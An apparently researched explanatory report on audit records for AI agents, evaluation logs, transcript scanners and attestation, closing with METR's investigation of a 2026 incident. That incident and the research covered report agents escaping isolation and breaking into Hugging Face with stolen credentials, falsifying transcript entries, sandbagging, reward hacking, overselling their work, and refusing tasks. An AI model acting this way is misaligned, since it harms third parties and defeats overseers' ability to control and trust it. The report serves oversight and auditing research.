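Authorisation-transition records let an auditor replay permission changes in order and work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. For example, in one of the draft's samples, an agent with permission to write to the calendar creates an entry at 10:00. In another sample from the same trace, a user's approval at 10:02 changes the permission from reading to reading and writing. An auditor comparing the two would ask why the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before the user approved write access.

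The paper presents these as separate illustrations with placeholder field names, so the mismatch is presumably an accident. However, the transition record names the user who gave the approval but not the agent whose permission changed. Two agents appear in the trace, so the auditor couldn't be sure that the two records concerned the same permission.

Ideally, a separate auditing service would collect the records, sign them and enter the important ones in a transparency log, with machine attestation as an option. Alternatively, each agent's operator could run its own store and send its records to the store of whichever agent it is dealing with. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in the operators, but each company would hold a copy of what the other sent at the time, which the other could not quietly change later.

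Companies cannot yet build any of this in a way that would work between them. The draft lists six areas for future specifications, including the record formats, the web headers and an interface for auditors to search the records.

### The flight booking, record by record

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To ask for a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents was at fault.

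The draft describes the problem but doesn't show the records. The five records below are invented, for a traveller who wants to fly from Dublin to Rome on 20 November. They all carry the trace identifier `trip-7f3a`.

| Record | Time | Kind | Written by | Content | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | 10:00:05 | Interaction | Traveller's app | "Find me a cheap flight to Rome on 20 November" | – |
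| auth-1 | 10:01:10 | Authorisation transition | Traveller's app | Traveller approves; the agent may now book as well as search, in economy, up to €200 | int-1 |
| del-1 | 10:01:12 | Delegation | Traveller's agent | Agency's agent may book, in economy, up to €200 | auth-1 |
| del-2 | 10:01:15 | Delegation | Agency's agent | Airline's agent may book | del-1 |
| act-1 | 10:01:19 | Action | Airline's booking service | Business-class ticket, non-refundable, €1,140 | del-2 |

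In the draft's format, del-2 would look like this:

```
{
  "event_id":  "del-2",
  "trace_id":  "trip-7f3a",
  "parent_id": "del-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-01T10:01:15Z",
  "type":      "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "agency-agent" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "airline-agent" },
  "scope":     ["flight.book"],
  "constraints": { "expires_at": "2026-10-01T10:30:00Z" }
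}
```

An auditor could find the fault in five steps:

1. Ask all three companies for every record with the identifier `trip-7f3a`.
2. Put the records in order by following each one back to its parent. Timestamps alone are risky, because the companies' clocks may differ by more than the few seconds between these events.
3. Work out what the traveller had authorised at the time of the booking. According to auth-1, this was an economy ticket for up to €200.
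4. Compare each delegation with the one before it. An agent shouldn't pass on more authority than it received.
5. Compare the booking with the last delegation.

The first three records agree, but del-2 drops the limits on cabin and price and keeps only an expiry time. The agency's agent is therefore at fault. The airline's agent sold a very expensive seat, but it did not exceed any limit it had received.

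The same comparison would have pointed elsewhere if the records had been different:

| First record to go wrong | What the auditor would see | At fault |
|---|---|---|
| del-1 | No limits, although auth-1 contains them | Traveller's own agent |
| del-2 | No limits, although del-1 contains them | Booking agency's agent |
| act-1 | Business class for €1,140, although del-2 allows only economy up to €200 | Airline's agent |

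The traveller may be angriest that the ticket is non-refundable, but that breaks no instruction, because nobody set a condition on refunds. If the traveller had also never approved a price or a cabin, the records would show how each agent interpreted "cheap", but there would be no clear breach.

The example also depends on fields that don't exist yet. The draft's sample delegation record has a scope and an expiry time, but no field for a fare limit. The three companies would need a shared way to express "economy, up to €200". Otherwise, the agency's software might drop the limit because it couldn't read it.

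The companies are more likely to dispute what happened than to admit fault. Suppose the agency produces a version of del-2 that contains the limits, and the airline says it received none. The agency wrote del-2 about its own agent, so the auditor should check what the airline's booking service recorded when the request arrived. In the draft's design, the access token contains a cryptographically protected record of who delegated to whom. If the token also contained the limits, the auditor could easily detect an altered copy of del-2. If the limits were only in the text of a message that nobody kept, the auditor couldn't tell which company was right.

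The agency might also refuse to produce del-2. The airline's record would still list del-2 as its parent, so the auditor would at least know that a record was missing and which agent should have written it. If the airline refused as well, the traveller would have only a ticket and their own agent's records. The architecture has no remedy for a service that won't keep records, as its authors admit. Contracts or laws might provide one, for instance if booking agencies refused to work with airlines that kept no such records.

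The architecture also does not prevent collusion. If all three operators agreed on a false story, they could write and register five consistent records. The main evidence against them would then be the traveller's memory and bank statement.

The paper also excludes the alignment of the model behind the agent, meaning whether the model is trying to do what the user wants. The records show that the agency's agent dropped the limits, but not whether the cause was a badly written prompt, an ordinary mistake by the model or an instruction to earn more commission. To find out, an auditor would need the agency's prompts, its configuration history and preferably the agent's recorded reasoning, though that reasoning might not reflect the real cause.

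### Two proposed formats

Two other drafts define records in more detail. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a short record for each action, while *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one record for a whole session. Kühlewind and Birkholz name the session format as the main candidate for conversations between users and agents. The table compares the March 2026 version of the first draft with the February 2026 version of the second.

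| | Sharif | Birkholz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main fields | Agent and version, session, time, kind of action, outcome, level of trust | Session, model and provider, then a list of messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events |
| Content | Mostly hashes of inputs, outputs and tool arguments | The messages, arguments and results themselves |
| Integrity method | SHA-256 hash chain within each session, plus optional signatures | A signature over the whole session record, which can also go into a SCITT transparency log |
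| Who signs | The agent, with its own key | Not fixed; an optional field names the tool that made the record, as distinct from the agent |

Sharif's format has only eleven compulsory fields, so it would be fairly easy to adopt. Usefully, it requires every session to end with a closing record, so a session that stops abruptly looks suspicious, although anyone who controls the agent's log could write a new ending. An optional field for human overrides records the operator's identity, the reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. The language model's identity is also optional, which is a strange choice for an audit trail because a new model can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent's version number stays the same.

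The main weakness is that the agent signs its own log and the format doesn't require a separate recorder. Sharif's reliance on hashes protects privacy but can leave an investigator with very little evidence. The record of a delegation must include the other agent's identifier and level of trust, and a hash of the task description, but the limits on the task are optional. In the flight case, the agency could follow the format and give the auditor only a hash of its request to the airline. If nobody had kept the text, the auditor couldn't tell whether the request included the €200 limit.

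Joining the records would also be difficult, because a delegation record in Sharif's format identifies the other agent but has no field for a trace identifier that both companies share. The agency and the airline would have separate sessions, each with its own chain, and an airline agent that handles hundreds of bookings a minute could have many sessions that might match the agency's.

The session format would help more with the flight, because the record would include the text of the agency's message to the airline. It would also suit the bank, because it can store a change to a system prompt as a system event, and the bank's engineer made such a change when replacing T7 with T8. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele base the format on eleven requirements that they found across laws and standards. One of their sources, the European specification ETSI TS 104 223, calls for an audit log of changes to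 system prompts.

But the format makes timestamps optional for every entry, so a valid record could leave out when anything happened. The signature covers the session record but not the attached summary, which repeats the session's identifier, vendor and start time. Someone could change that summary without invalidating the signature, so auditors should rely on the values inside the signed record. The format also allows extra fields of any kind. A company could use one for a shared trace identifier, but another company's software wouldn't be programmed to look for it.

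A signature can't prove that a record matches an agent's actual behaviour if the recording tool missed a call or the agent gave it false information, although slides for the March 2026 IETF meeting promised "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". The records are meant to expose, for example, an agent whose visible reasoning differs from the reasoning behind its actions, or one that deliberately does badly in tests (Birkholz and colleagues, August version of the draft). An accurate record could help someone compare an agent's behaviour in tests and in use, but it can't reveal reasoning that the agent never wrote down.

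Other authors seem to have taken more interest in the session format than in Sharif's. IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists other drafts that refer to it. According to IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* slides, one of them would carry the records inside vCon, an existing format for storing conversations. A call centre could then keep a customer's phone call and the AI agent's later actions in one file.

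For now, companies that want to exchange records have to agree on the details directly. Sharif's March version expired on 29 September 2026 and gives August 2026 as the start of the EU logging duties, which lawmakers have since postponed. The other drafts could change just as quickly. A shared trace identifier and a record of every limit passed to another agent are worth agreeing on first, because companies can convert field names later but can't recover a limit that nobody recorded.

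## How are evaluations recorded, and what tools help others check them?

According to Record 2 of the bank's trail, BankGPT answered 93% of 1,000 mortgage questions acceptably. To check that figure, an auditor would have to repeat the test or reread the answers, but the record doesn't contain enough information to do either.

### Why a score is hard to check

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A harness is the software that puts the questions to the model and scores its replies. Two harnesses can produce very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark because they may, for instance, word a question differently or use different methods to pick out the model's choice from a longer reply. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta. Its reported scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice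 test of academic and professional knowledge, include both 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference came from the harness.

The scoring rule also has to cover replies that the software can't read. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a small Llama model scored 51.4% on MMLU questions, or 57.4% with the unreadable replies left out. Either figure is defensible, but readers can't tell which one they are looking at if the record only gives "accuracy".

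Some measures have ambiguous names. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Two common versions start from the same total prediction error, L, but divide it by different things:

token perplexity = e^(L / number of tokens)

word perplexity = e^(L / number of words)

Researchers often use perplexity to measure how much compression harms a model. The uncompressed Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 or 8.79 on the same standard text, depending on how perplexity is calculated. Someone who took the first number from one paper and the second from another could wrongly conclude that compression had badly damaged the model.

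Batzner and colleagues also reran fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a widely used evaluation suite, on three models. They compared the new scores with the official ones answer by answer, which revealed causes of differences that can't be seen in an overall score. On one benchmark, the software had selected different questions because the order of the data had changed, so the answers couldn't be compared. On another, the official replies from the Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the new replies contained text and scored slightly higher. On a third, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the models' output.

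An auditor needs a list of every run, including those that crashed or that someone stopped. Suppose the bank's engineers ran the January test five times, got 88%, 90%, 89%, 91% and 93%, and filed only the last. Record 2 would be accurate, but it would mislead an auditor who didn't know about the four lower scores.

### Inspect: the log of a single test

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also uses it. Inspect writes a log file for every task it evaluates. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the file contains the task, model, creation time, generation settings, overall results, number of tokens used and any error. It also contains every sample, meaning a test question with its input, output, target answer and score. With this file, the bank's auditor could recalculate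 the 93% and dispute individual scores.

Inspect writes a log even if a run crashes or someone interrupts it, and a status field shows whether the run finished. A retry creates a new file with the same task identifier and leaves the old one in place, so an auditor who has the whole folder can count the retries. But a retry can reuse completed answers from the first attempt. This saves money, but a single score may then combine answers from different days, and the provider of a hosted model might have changed the model in between.

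Evaluators sometimes need to correct a score, for example because the automatic grader had a bug. Inspect's editing function keeps the original score and records the reason for the change and the editor's name, but the editor can type any name. The log is also an ordinary file, so anyone with write access can alter it without using this function. To use the log as evidence, the bank would have to hash it when the run ends and give the hash to an outsider to keep.

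By default, Inspect stores the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. If an auditor may later need the exact request sent to the provider for a particular question, someone has to turn on full logging before the test. Bugs can also leave gaps in the log. Inspect's changelog includes a fix to stop agents' commands from bypassing the transcript recording, so an auditor should find out which version of Inspect produced a log.

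A single command extracts the whole configuration from an evaluation log so that someone else can run the same test. If the model is hosted, however, the new run may not use the same model.

### Every Eval Ever: a common format for results

Most published scores don't come with an Inspect log. They appear in papers, leaderboards and the output of other harnesses, and Batzner and colleagues counted 31 formats. Their attempt at a common format, Every Eval Ever, consists of a schema, software that converts results from three major harnesses, and a public database that anyone can contribute to. Each record covers one run.

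| Part of the record | Main contents | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| `source_metadata` | `source_type`, `evaluator_relationship` | Whether the result comes from a run or from a paper or leaderboard, and whether the model's developer, a third party or the contributor ran the test |
| `eval_library` | Name and version | Which harness produced the score |
| `model_info` | Developer and model name, `inference_platform` or `inference_engine` | Which model answered, and on whose servers or with what local software |
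| `generation_config` | Temperature (how random the output is), number of samples, stop sequences | Whether two runs used the same settings |
| `evaluation_results` | Score, uncertainty and `metric_config`, which gives the type and range of the score and whether lower is better | What the number means |
| `_samples.jsonl`, an optional separate file | Prompts, outputs, reference answers, scores and tool calls | How the model did on each question |

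The field that records whether lower scores are better matters because a score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language but poor on many coding tests.

The database accepts incomplete records and marks unknown settings as missing instead of assuming default values. Contributors can't change a record once the project has accepted it, so they have to publish a correction or retraction. The database also keeps conflicting results, including both LLaMA scores. This suits an archive, but users have to find the duplicates themselves.

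On 4 May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Every record named the model, but on average across the 31 formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature and 27% gave the platform that ran the model. These averages give small formats as much weight as large ones. When every result is counted equally, the platform is missing from 98%.

The schema is still changing. In July 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* of version 0.2.2 listed 79 open comments and no resolved ones. Contributors hadn't agreed on how to define `evaluator_relationship`, which an auditor would use to separate developers' own results from independent ones. The schema also had no way to mark a score as an average over several benchmarks, so one user's software relied on guesswork to identify these averages.

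### OpenEval: the individual answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that evaluators should publish every question and answer by default, because nobody can judge from a total score whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to. Their archive, OpenEval, contained 10 million responses to 155,000 items when they described it. The OpenEval website lists over 225,000 items from 64 benchmarks but only 8 million responses, so anyone who cites the archive should give the date and version.

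Each OpenEval entry covers one item, meaning a single question or task, and lists different models' responses to it. The record of each response includes the exact input, any worked examples in the prompt, the system instruction, the settings, the tools available and the output. The entry also describes how the response was scored. In the website's example, the model GPT-4o marked an answer against a checklist and gave it 0.78. An auditor who doubts that score can apply the same checklist by hand.

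With a record like this, the bank's auditor could have searched the 1,000 mortgage questions and found that none concerned irregular incomes, even if nobody had mentioned this in record 2.

The usual objection to publishing test questions is that developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make later scores meaningless. Jiang and colleagues consider this risk manageable. A test owner can also publish old questions and give the current ones only to auditors, but outsiders would then be checking a test that is no longer in use.

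### Evaluation Cards: what is missing from public results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a website that combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Its design is based on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with people who run evaluations or use the results. The paper reports 10 interviews and 101,843 results in its abstract, but 12 interviews and 101,955 results in its main text. Both give 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

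A card traces each score to its source through five levels. For example, it shows that the score in "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" is accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. The card also has four signals: whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports of it agree. Instead of a grade, researchers see the missing fields by name, and policymakers see a sentence in plain language.

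The site's data also allowed Reuel and colleagues to measure the gaps in public reporting:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the record include the basic settings? | 96.5% of results lack at least one |
| For tests of agents, does it include the plan and limits of the evaluation? | None do |
| How complete is a typical benchmark's documentation? | 10.7% of the schema (median) |
| Has more than one party reported the result? | 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs have a single reporter |
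| If several organisations report the same measure, do they agree? | In 94 of 181 cases (51.9%), the scores differ by more than the 5% threshold |

For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and third parties had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' records contained 16.6% of them.

These figures describe what the database holds, and the conversion software may have missed settings reported in a paper's appendix. The last row needs the most caution. It covers only 181 cases, and among all pairs with more than one reporter, 7.2% differ by that much. The threshold also doesn't account for chance. If two evaluators each drew their own 100 questions for a model that gets half of such questions right, their scores would differ by more than five points over 40% of the time, even if neither made an error. The finding on missing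 settings is much more reliable, and it means that readers usually can't tell whether a disagreement is due to chance, the harness or a more serious problem.

### How software reads transcripts

Scores also leave out how a model reached its answers. An agent can pass a hacking test by finding the solution on the internet, or fail a coding test because a tool was missing. Someone has to read the transcript to discover this, and a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*.

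Evaluators use scanners, programs that search transcripts for a given pattern. Simple scanners look for phrases such as "permission denied". Others use a language model to judge the transcript against a rubric, a set of written criteria.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to analyse logs and works through an example. The researchers include staff of UK AISI, CAISI and the evaluation organisation METR. In the example, an agent attempted 40 hacking challenges ten times each and scored surprisingly low. The researchers removed incomplete runs and read some of the low-scoring transcripts, where they found agents declining steps as "too dangerous". Searching for words like "sorry" found some refusals, but models refuse in too many ways for this to work reliably.

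They then wrote a rubric with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal, in which the agent never attempts the task. When they tried the scanner on ten transcripts and then twenty, the language model sometimes carried on with the hacking challenge instead of grading it, so they clarified the instructions. Finally, they compared the scanner's verdicts with a researcher's labels. They found agents that gave up by claiming the task was impossible, and widened the definition of indirect refusal to include them.

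Which transcripts people read matters as much as the rubric. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading both passes and failures, transcripts of different lengths, runs that hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. People who label transcripts should preferably not see the scanner's verdict first. They should also read some transcripts that the scanner did not flag, to find out what it misses.

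Several tools support this work:

| Tool | Maker | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect Scout | UK AISI and Meridian Labs | Runs word-based or model-based scanners over thousands of transcripts and compares the verdicts with human labels |
| Docent | Transluce | Searches and groups transcripts, helps users turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a rubric, and stores human labels |
| CAISI's review system | CAISI | Has three models score each transcript against a rubric for known ways to cheat |
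| Hawk | METR | Runs Scout scanners on a large scale, including one for broken test environments |

An auditor may be able to use a different tool from the one the evaluator used. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* page lists several other logging products whose transcripts Scout can read, and Docent can import Inspect logs.

Language models that review transcripts sometimes report things that aren't there, and a good tool makes this easy to catch. In CAISI's (2025) system, each reviewing model has to cite the relevant messages, justify its score and give a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported a case only if the average confidence was at least 5. The reviewing models also receive the intended solution, because without it they can mistake a shortcut for clever work. Transluce separates database queries from steps in which a language model reads text. An auditor can rerun the queries and will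 get the same result on the same data, but has to test the reading steps for accuracy.

### How accurate are they?

Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 for the refusal scanner on 400 samples. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases that the scanner finds, and 1 is perfect. The scanner also chose the correct category from the four available 99% of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model but gives the scores for Sonnet 4, so it's unclear which model produced them. Refusals are also relatively easy to recognise, and a single researcher supplied the labels.

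METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, some of which show reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting the test) or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). METR used language models as monitors to pick these out, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 0.5. When METR allowed false alarms on 5% of the good transcripts, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones.

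The monitors needed access to the agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging, because the agent's visible output often gave no sign of it. Most of the sandbagging in MALT came from models that METR had told to sandbag, and they were often obvious about it, so a subtler agent would presumably be harder to catch. METR warns that good results on MALT are not enough to show that a monitor would detect real risks.

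### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a company has a million transcripts, and 0.1% of them contain a real problem. A scanner flags 95% of those (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the transcripts without a problem (its false-alarm rate).

| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

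Only 950 of the 10,940 flags (8.7%) are real, because there are 999 harmless transcripts for every harmful one. At the rates METR measured, a sensitivity of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, there would be 850 real flags and 49,950 false ones, so a reviewer would read about 60 flagged transcripts to find one problem.

A flag is therefore a reason to review a transcript, and a company that disciplined staff or reported an incident based on a flag alone would usually be wrong. At five minutes each, reviewing 10,940 transcripts would take one person about 912 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work. Reviewers who see eleven false alarms in every twelve flags may also start to dismiss flags too quickly.

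How many flags people need to review depends on what the review is for. To estimate how common the problem is, they could read a random 500 of the flagged transcripts. They would expect to find about 43 real cases, which would put the total among the flags at roughly 950, give or take 270. But if each real case means a customer is owed compensation, someone has to read all 10,940 flagged transcripts.

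A second scanner can shorten the list. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, it would leave about 900 real cases and 100 false alarms. But mistakes are rarely independent. Two language models may well misread an ambiguous transcript in the same way, so the company would have to measure the pair's error rates together.

The 50 missed cases are even harder to deal with. They are spread among 989,060 unflagged transcripts, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 20,000 at random to expect to find one. Planting known examples and counting how many the scanner finds is more practical, as is running a different kind of search and checking the cases where it and the scanner disagree. Planted examples only help if they resemble real cases, and METR worries that those in its own collection may not.

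Accuracy is also a poor way to report a scanner's quality. The scanner in the table is right 99.0% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. Auditors should report the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately, along with the number of labelled transcripts behind each estimate and the number of flags that people confirmed. For half of the flags in the example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner is that good, an auditor would have to run it on about 3,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm, and MALT has only 1,014 harmless transcripts that people have checked.

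The problem affects published research as well. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* scanned 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe "overselling" in about 155 of them (1.8%), meaning the agent seriously misrepresented what it had done or checked. To reduce false alarms, the researchers revised the rubric after reading flagged sessions and had a second model argue against every severe flag. But if the final judge wrongly flagged 1% of the sessions without severe overselling, more than half of the 155 would be mistakes. The study may also have missed cases, because omissions were harder to detect than false statements. To find an omission, the judge had to check the whole transcript for something that wasn't there.

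### Proving that a test ran on a particular model

All these checks assume that the logs are genuine. A developer could test one model and publish the score under another's name, or deploy the wrong version by mistake. One remedy is to run the test in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read. The developer can then authenticate the result with machine attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of what software is running.

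In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer doesn't have to show the auditor the model, and the auditor doesn't have to show the developer the test:

1. The enclave starts from publicly available software, creates an encryption key, and issues signed evidence of both.
2. The developer and the auditor check this evidence. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
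3. The enclave hashes everything it has received, runs the test and produces one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the enclave publishes it in a transparency log.
5. When someone later uses the model in an enclave, the software checks its hash against the log and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with signed evidence of the model that produced it and the score that model received.

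Under such a system, BankGPT's customer would have had proof of which model answered. To cover template T8 as well, the hardware would have to measure prompt templates, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes. In that design, a funding agency publishes hashes of the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software in advance, and an independent verifier compares them with what the enclave loaded.

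Schnabl and colleagues tested their protocol on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models. They compared it with ordinary machines:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
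| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

In the paper's tests, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ordinary processor's cost relative to the GPU's. A small test would still be affordable. If each of the bank's 1,000 questions took 300 tokens, the test would cost about $17 in the enclave and 36 cents on the GPU. Time is a bigger obstacle, since the test would take 45 hours in the enclave and 25 minutes on the GPU.

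The enclave could also run only a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in quantised (compressed) form, which probably explains some of its lower accuracy. The protocol can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but the score still applies only to the compressed version.

Newer hardware removes some of these limits. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on suitable GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price, but in 2025 this protection didn't extend across the multiple GPUs that large models need. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs and attests the processor and GPUs together. Attestation adds little delay, taking about 1.2 seconds for a processor and an H200 GPU in *EnclaveX* (2026).

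Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the test on hardware from two manufacturers would make a result harder to forge, but it would give thieves two chances to steal the model. Attestation also doesn't show whether the questions were good or whether the model recognised that it was being tested. If the test is public, the developer can practise on it in private and submit only the version that scores best, so the auditor has good reason to keep the questions secret.

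To preserve secrecy, the protocol releases only a single overall result, so readers would have strong proof of a score they couldn't examine. The enclave could also produce an encrypted log of every question and answer and include the log's hash in the signed statement. If anyone disputed the score, the auditor could then show the log to a regulator, who could confirm that it came from the same run.

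## What could investigators establish from the records of real incidents?

The bank and flight-booking examples are invented, and invented records tend to contain all the information an example needs. The records from a real incident in July 2026 were much messier. During OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation made contact with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

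OpenAI brought in METR, the evaluation organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. In it, METR is unusually open about the defects in the records and the mistakes the investigators may have made while working around them.

### What the investigators received

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

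The investigators had two main sources. One was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning and often many millions of tokens long. The other was a dump of 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which came to more than 70,000 separate messages and files. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask staff for each dataset.

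Just before the first visit, METR published a list of what it thought such an investigation needs. The table compares that list, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what METR got.

| What METR said investigators need | What it got |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents; access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the rest |
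| Complete transcripts | A nearly complete set, on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| To search training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either. This limited what anyone could learn about causes. METR could describe what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but it couldn't test whether they would have behaved differently with, for example, easier tasks. In the mortgage case, by contrast, the bank could rerun the customer's questions through the model with each template and compare the answers.

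OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the discussion evidently came from agents stuck on these tasks, but this evidence is indirect and doesn't show that the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if every task had been solvable.

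### How much of the activity did the transcripts cover?

For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Nobody knew what share of the attack these transcripts covered.

On the second visit, METR used the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete. Each message must have been written by some agent, so the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. A report that relied on the first set of transcripts would therefore have missed most of the attack, and without the message board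 METR might not have known.

OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time it chose them with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. METR sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable author of six more. It concluded that its transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's traffic, but captured only a bit over 90% of the activity. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because restarts had erased some of the agents' recent work. Others seem to end too early.

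With 93 of the 100 sampled messages traced, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The test also could not detect agents that never used the board, since they would be absent from both sources. METR found agents exchanging files elsewhere but judged this to be a small part of the total.

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, and all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

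### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. With hundreds of agents working at once, the investigators couldn't tell which agent had acted first or which had copied another.

They got around this by looking for moments when the records showed the real time, for instance because an agent had checked its computer's clock. They assumed the steps in between were evenly spaced. If the clock read 10:00 at an agent's 100th step and 10:20 at its 140th, they dated the 110th step to 10:05.

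To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the estimates are weakest where an agent rarely checked the clock.

Investigators can use times this accurate to establish which afternoon the attack took off, but not which of two agents acted first within the same minute. METR found three agents that seemed to have made a discovery before the agent whose version spread, but it couldn't rule out that its reconstructed times were wrong.

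OpenAI retrieved the exact times for 20 actions so that METR could check its estimates, but said that doing so for every action was not feasible with the time and computing power available. The defect was therefore in the transcripts that OpenAI could readily hand over. Organisations have good reason to try exporting their records before they need them.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

The three investigators couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in credits, or about $300 per transcript. The agents searched the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could.

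METR reports several errors. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified entries.

The analysts also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst who reviewed the case thought the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

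GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but says its method offered no protection against them. A model from another company could repeat part of the work as a safeguard, though this may be difficult. When Hugging Face tried commercial models for its investigation, their safety filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack. METR encountered similar filters until OpenAI gave it access without them.

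Some findings depend less on the analysts' judgment than others. A search for agents that considered alerting a human produced only ten hits, of which three to six were real, and none of those agents actually alerted one. Readers can check ten passages themselves, but they can't check a general impression of how well hundreds of agents worked together, and METR warns that its analysts may have exaggerated the cooperation.

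### OpenAI's control over the investigation

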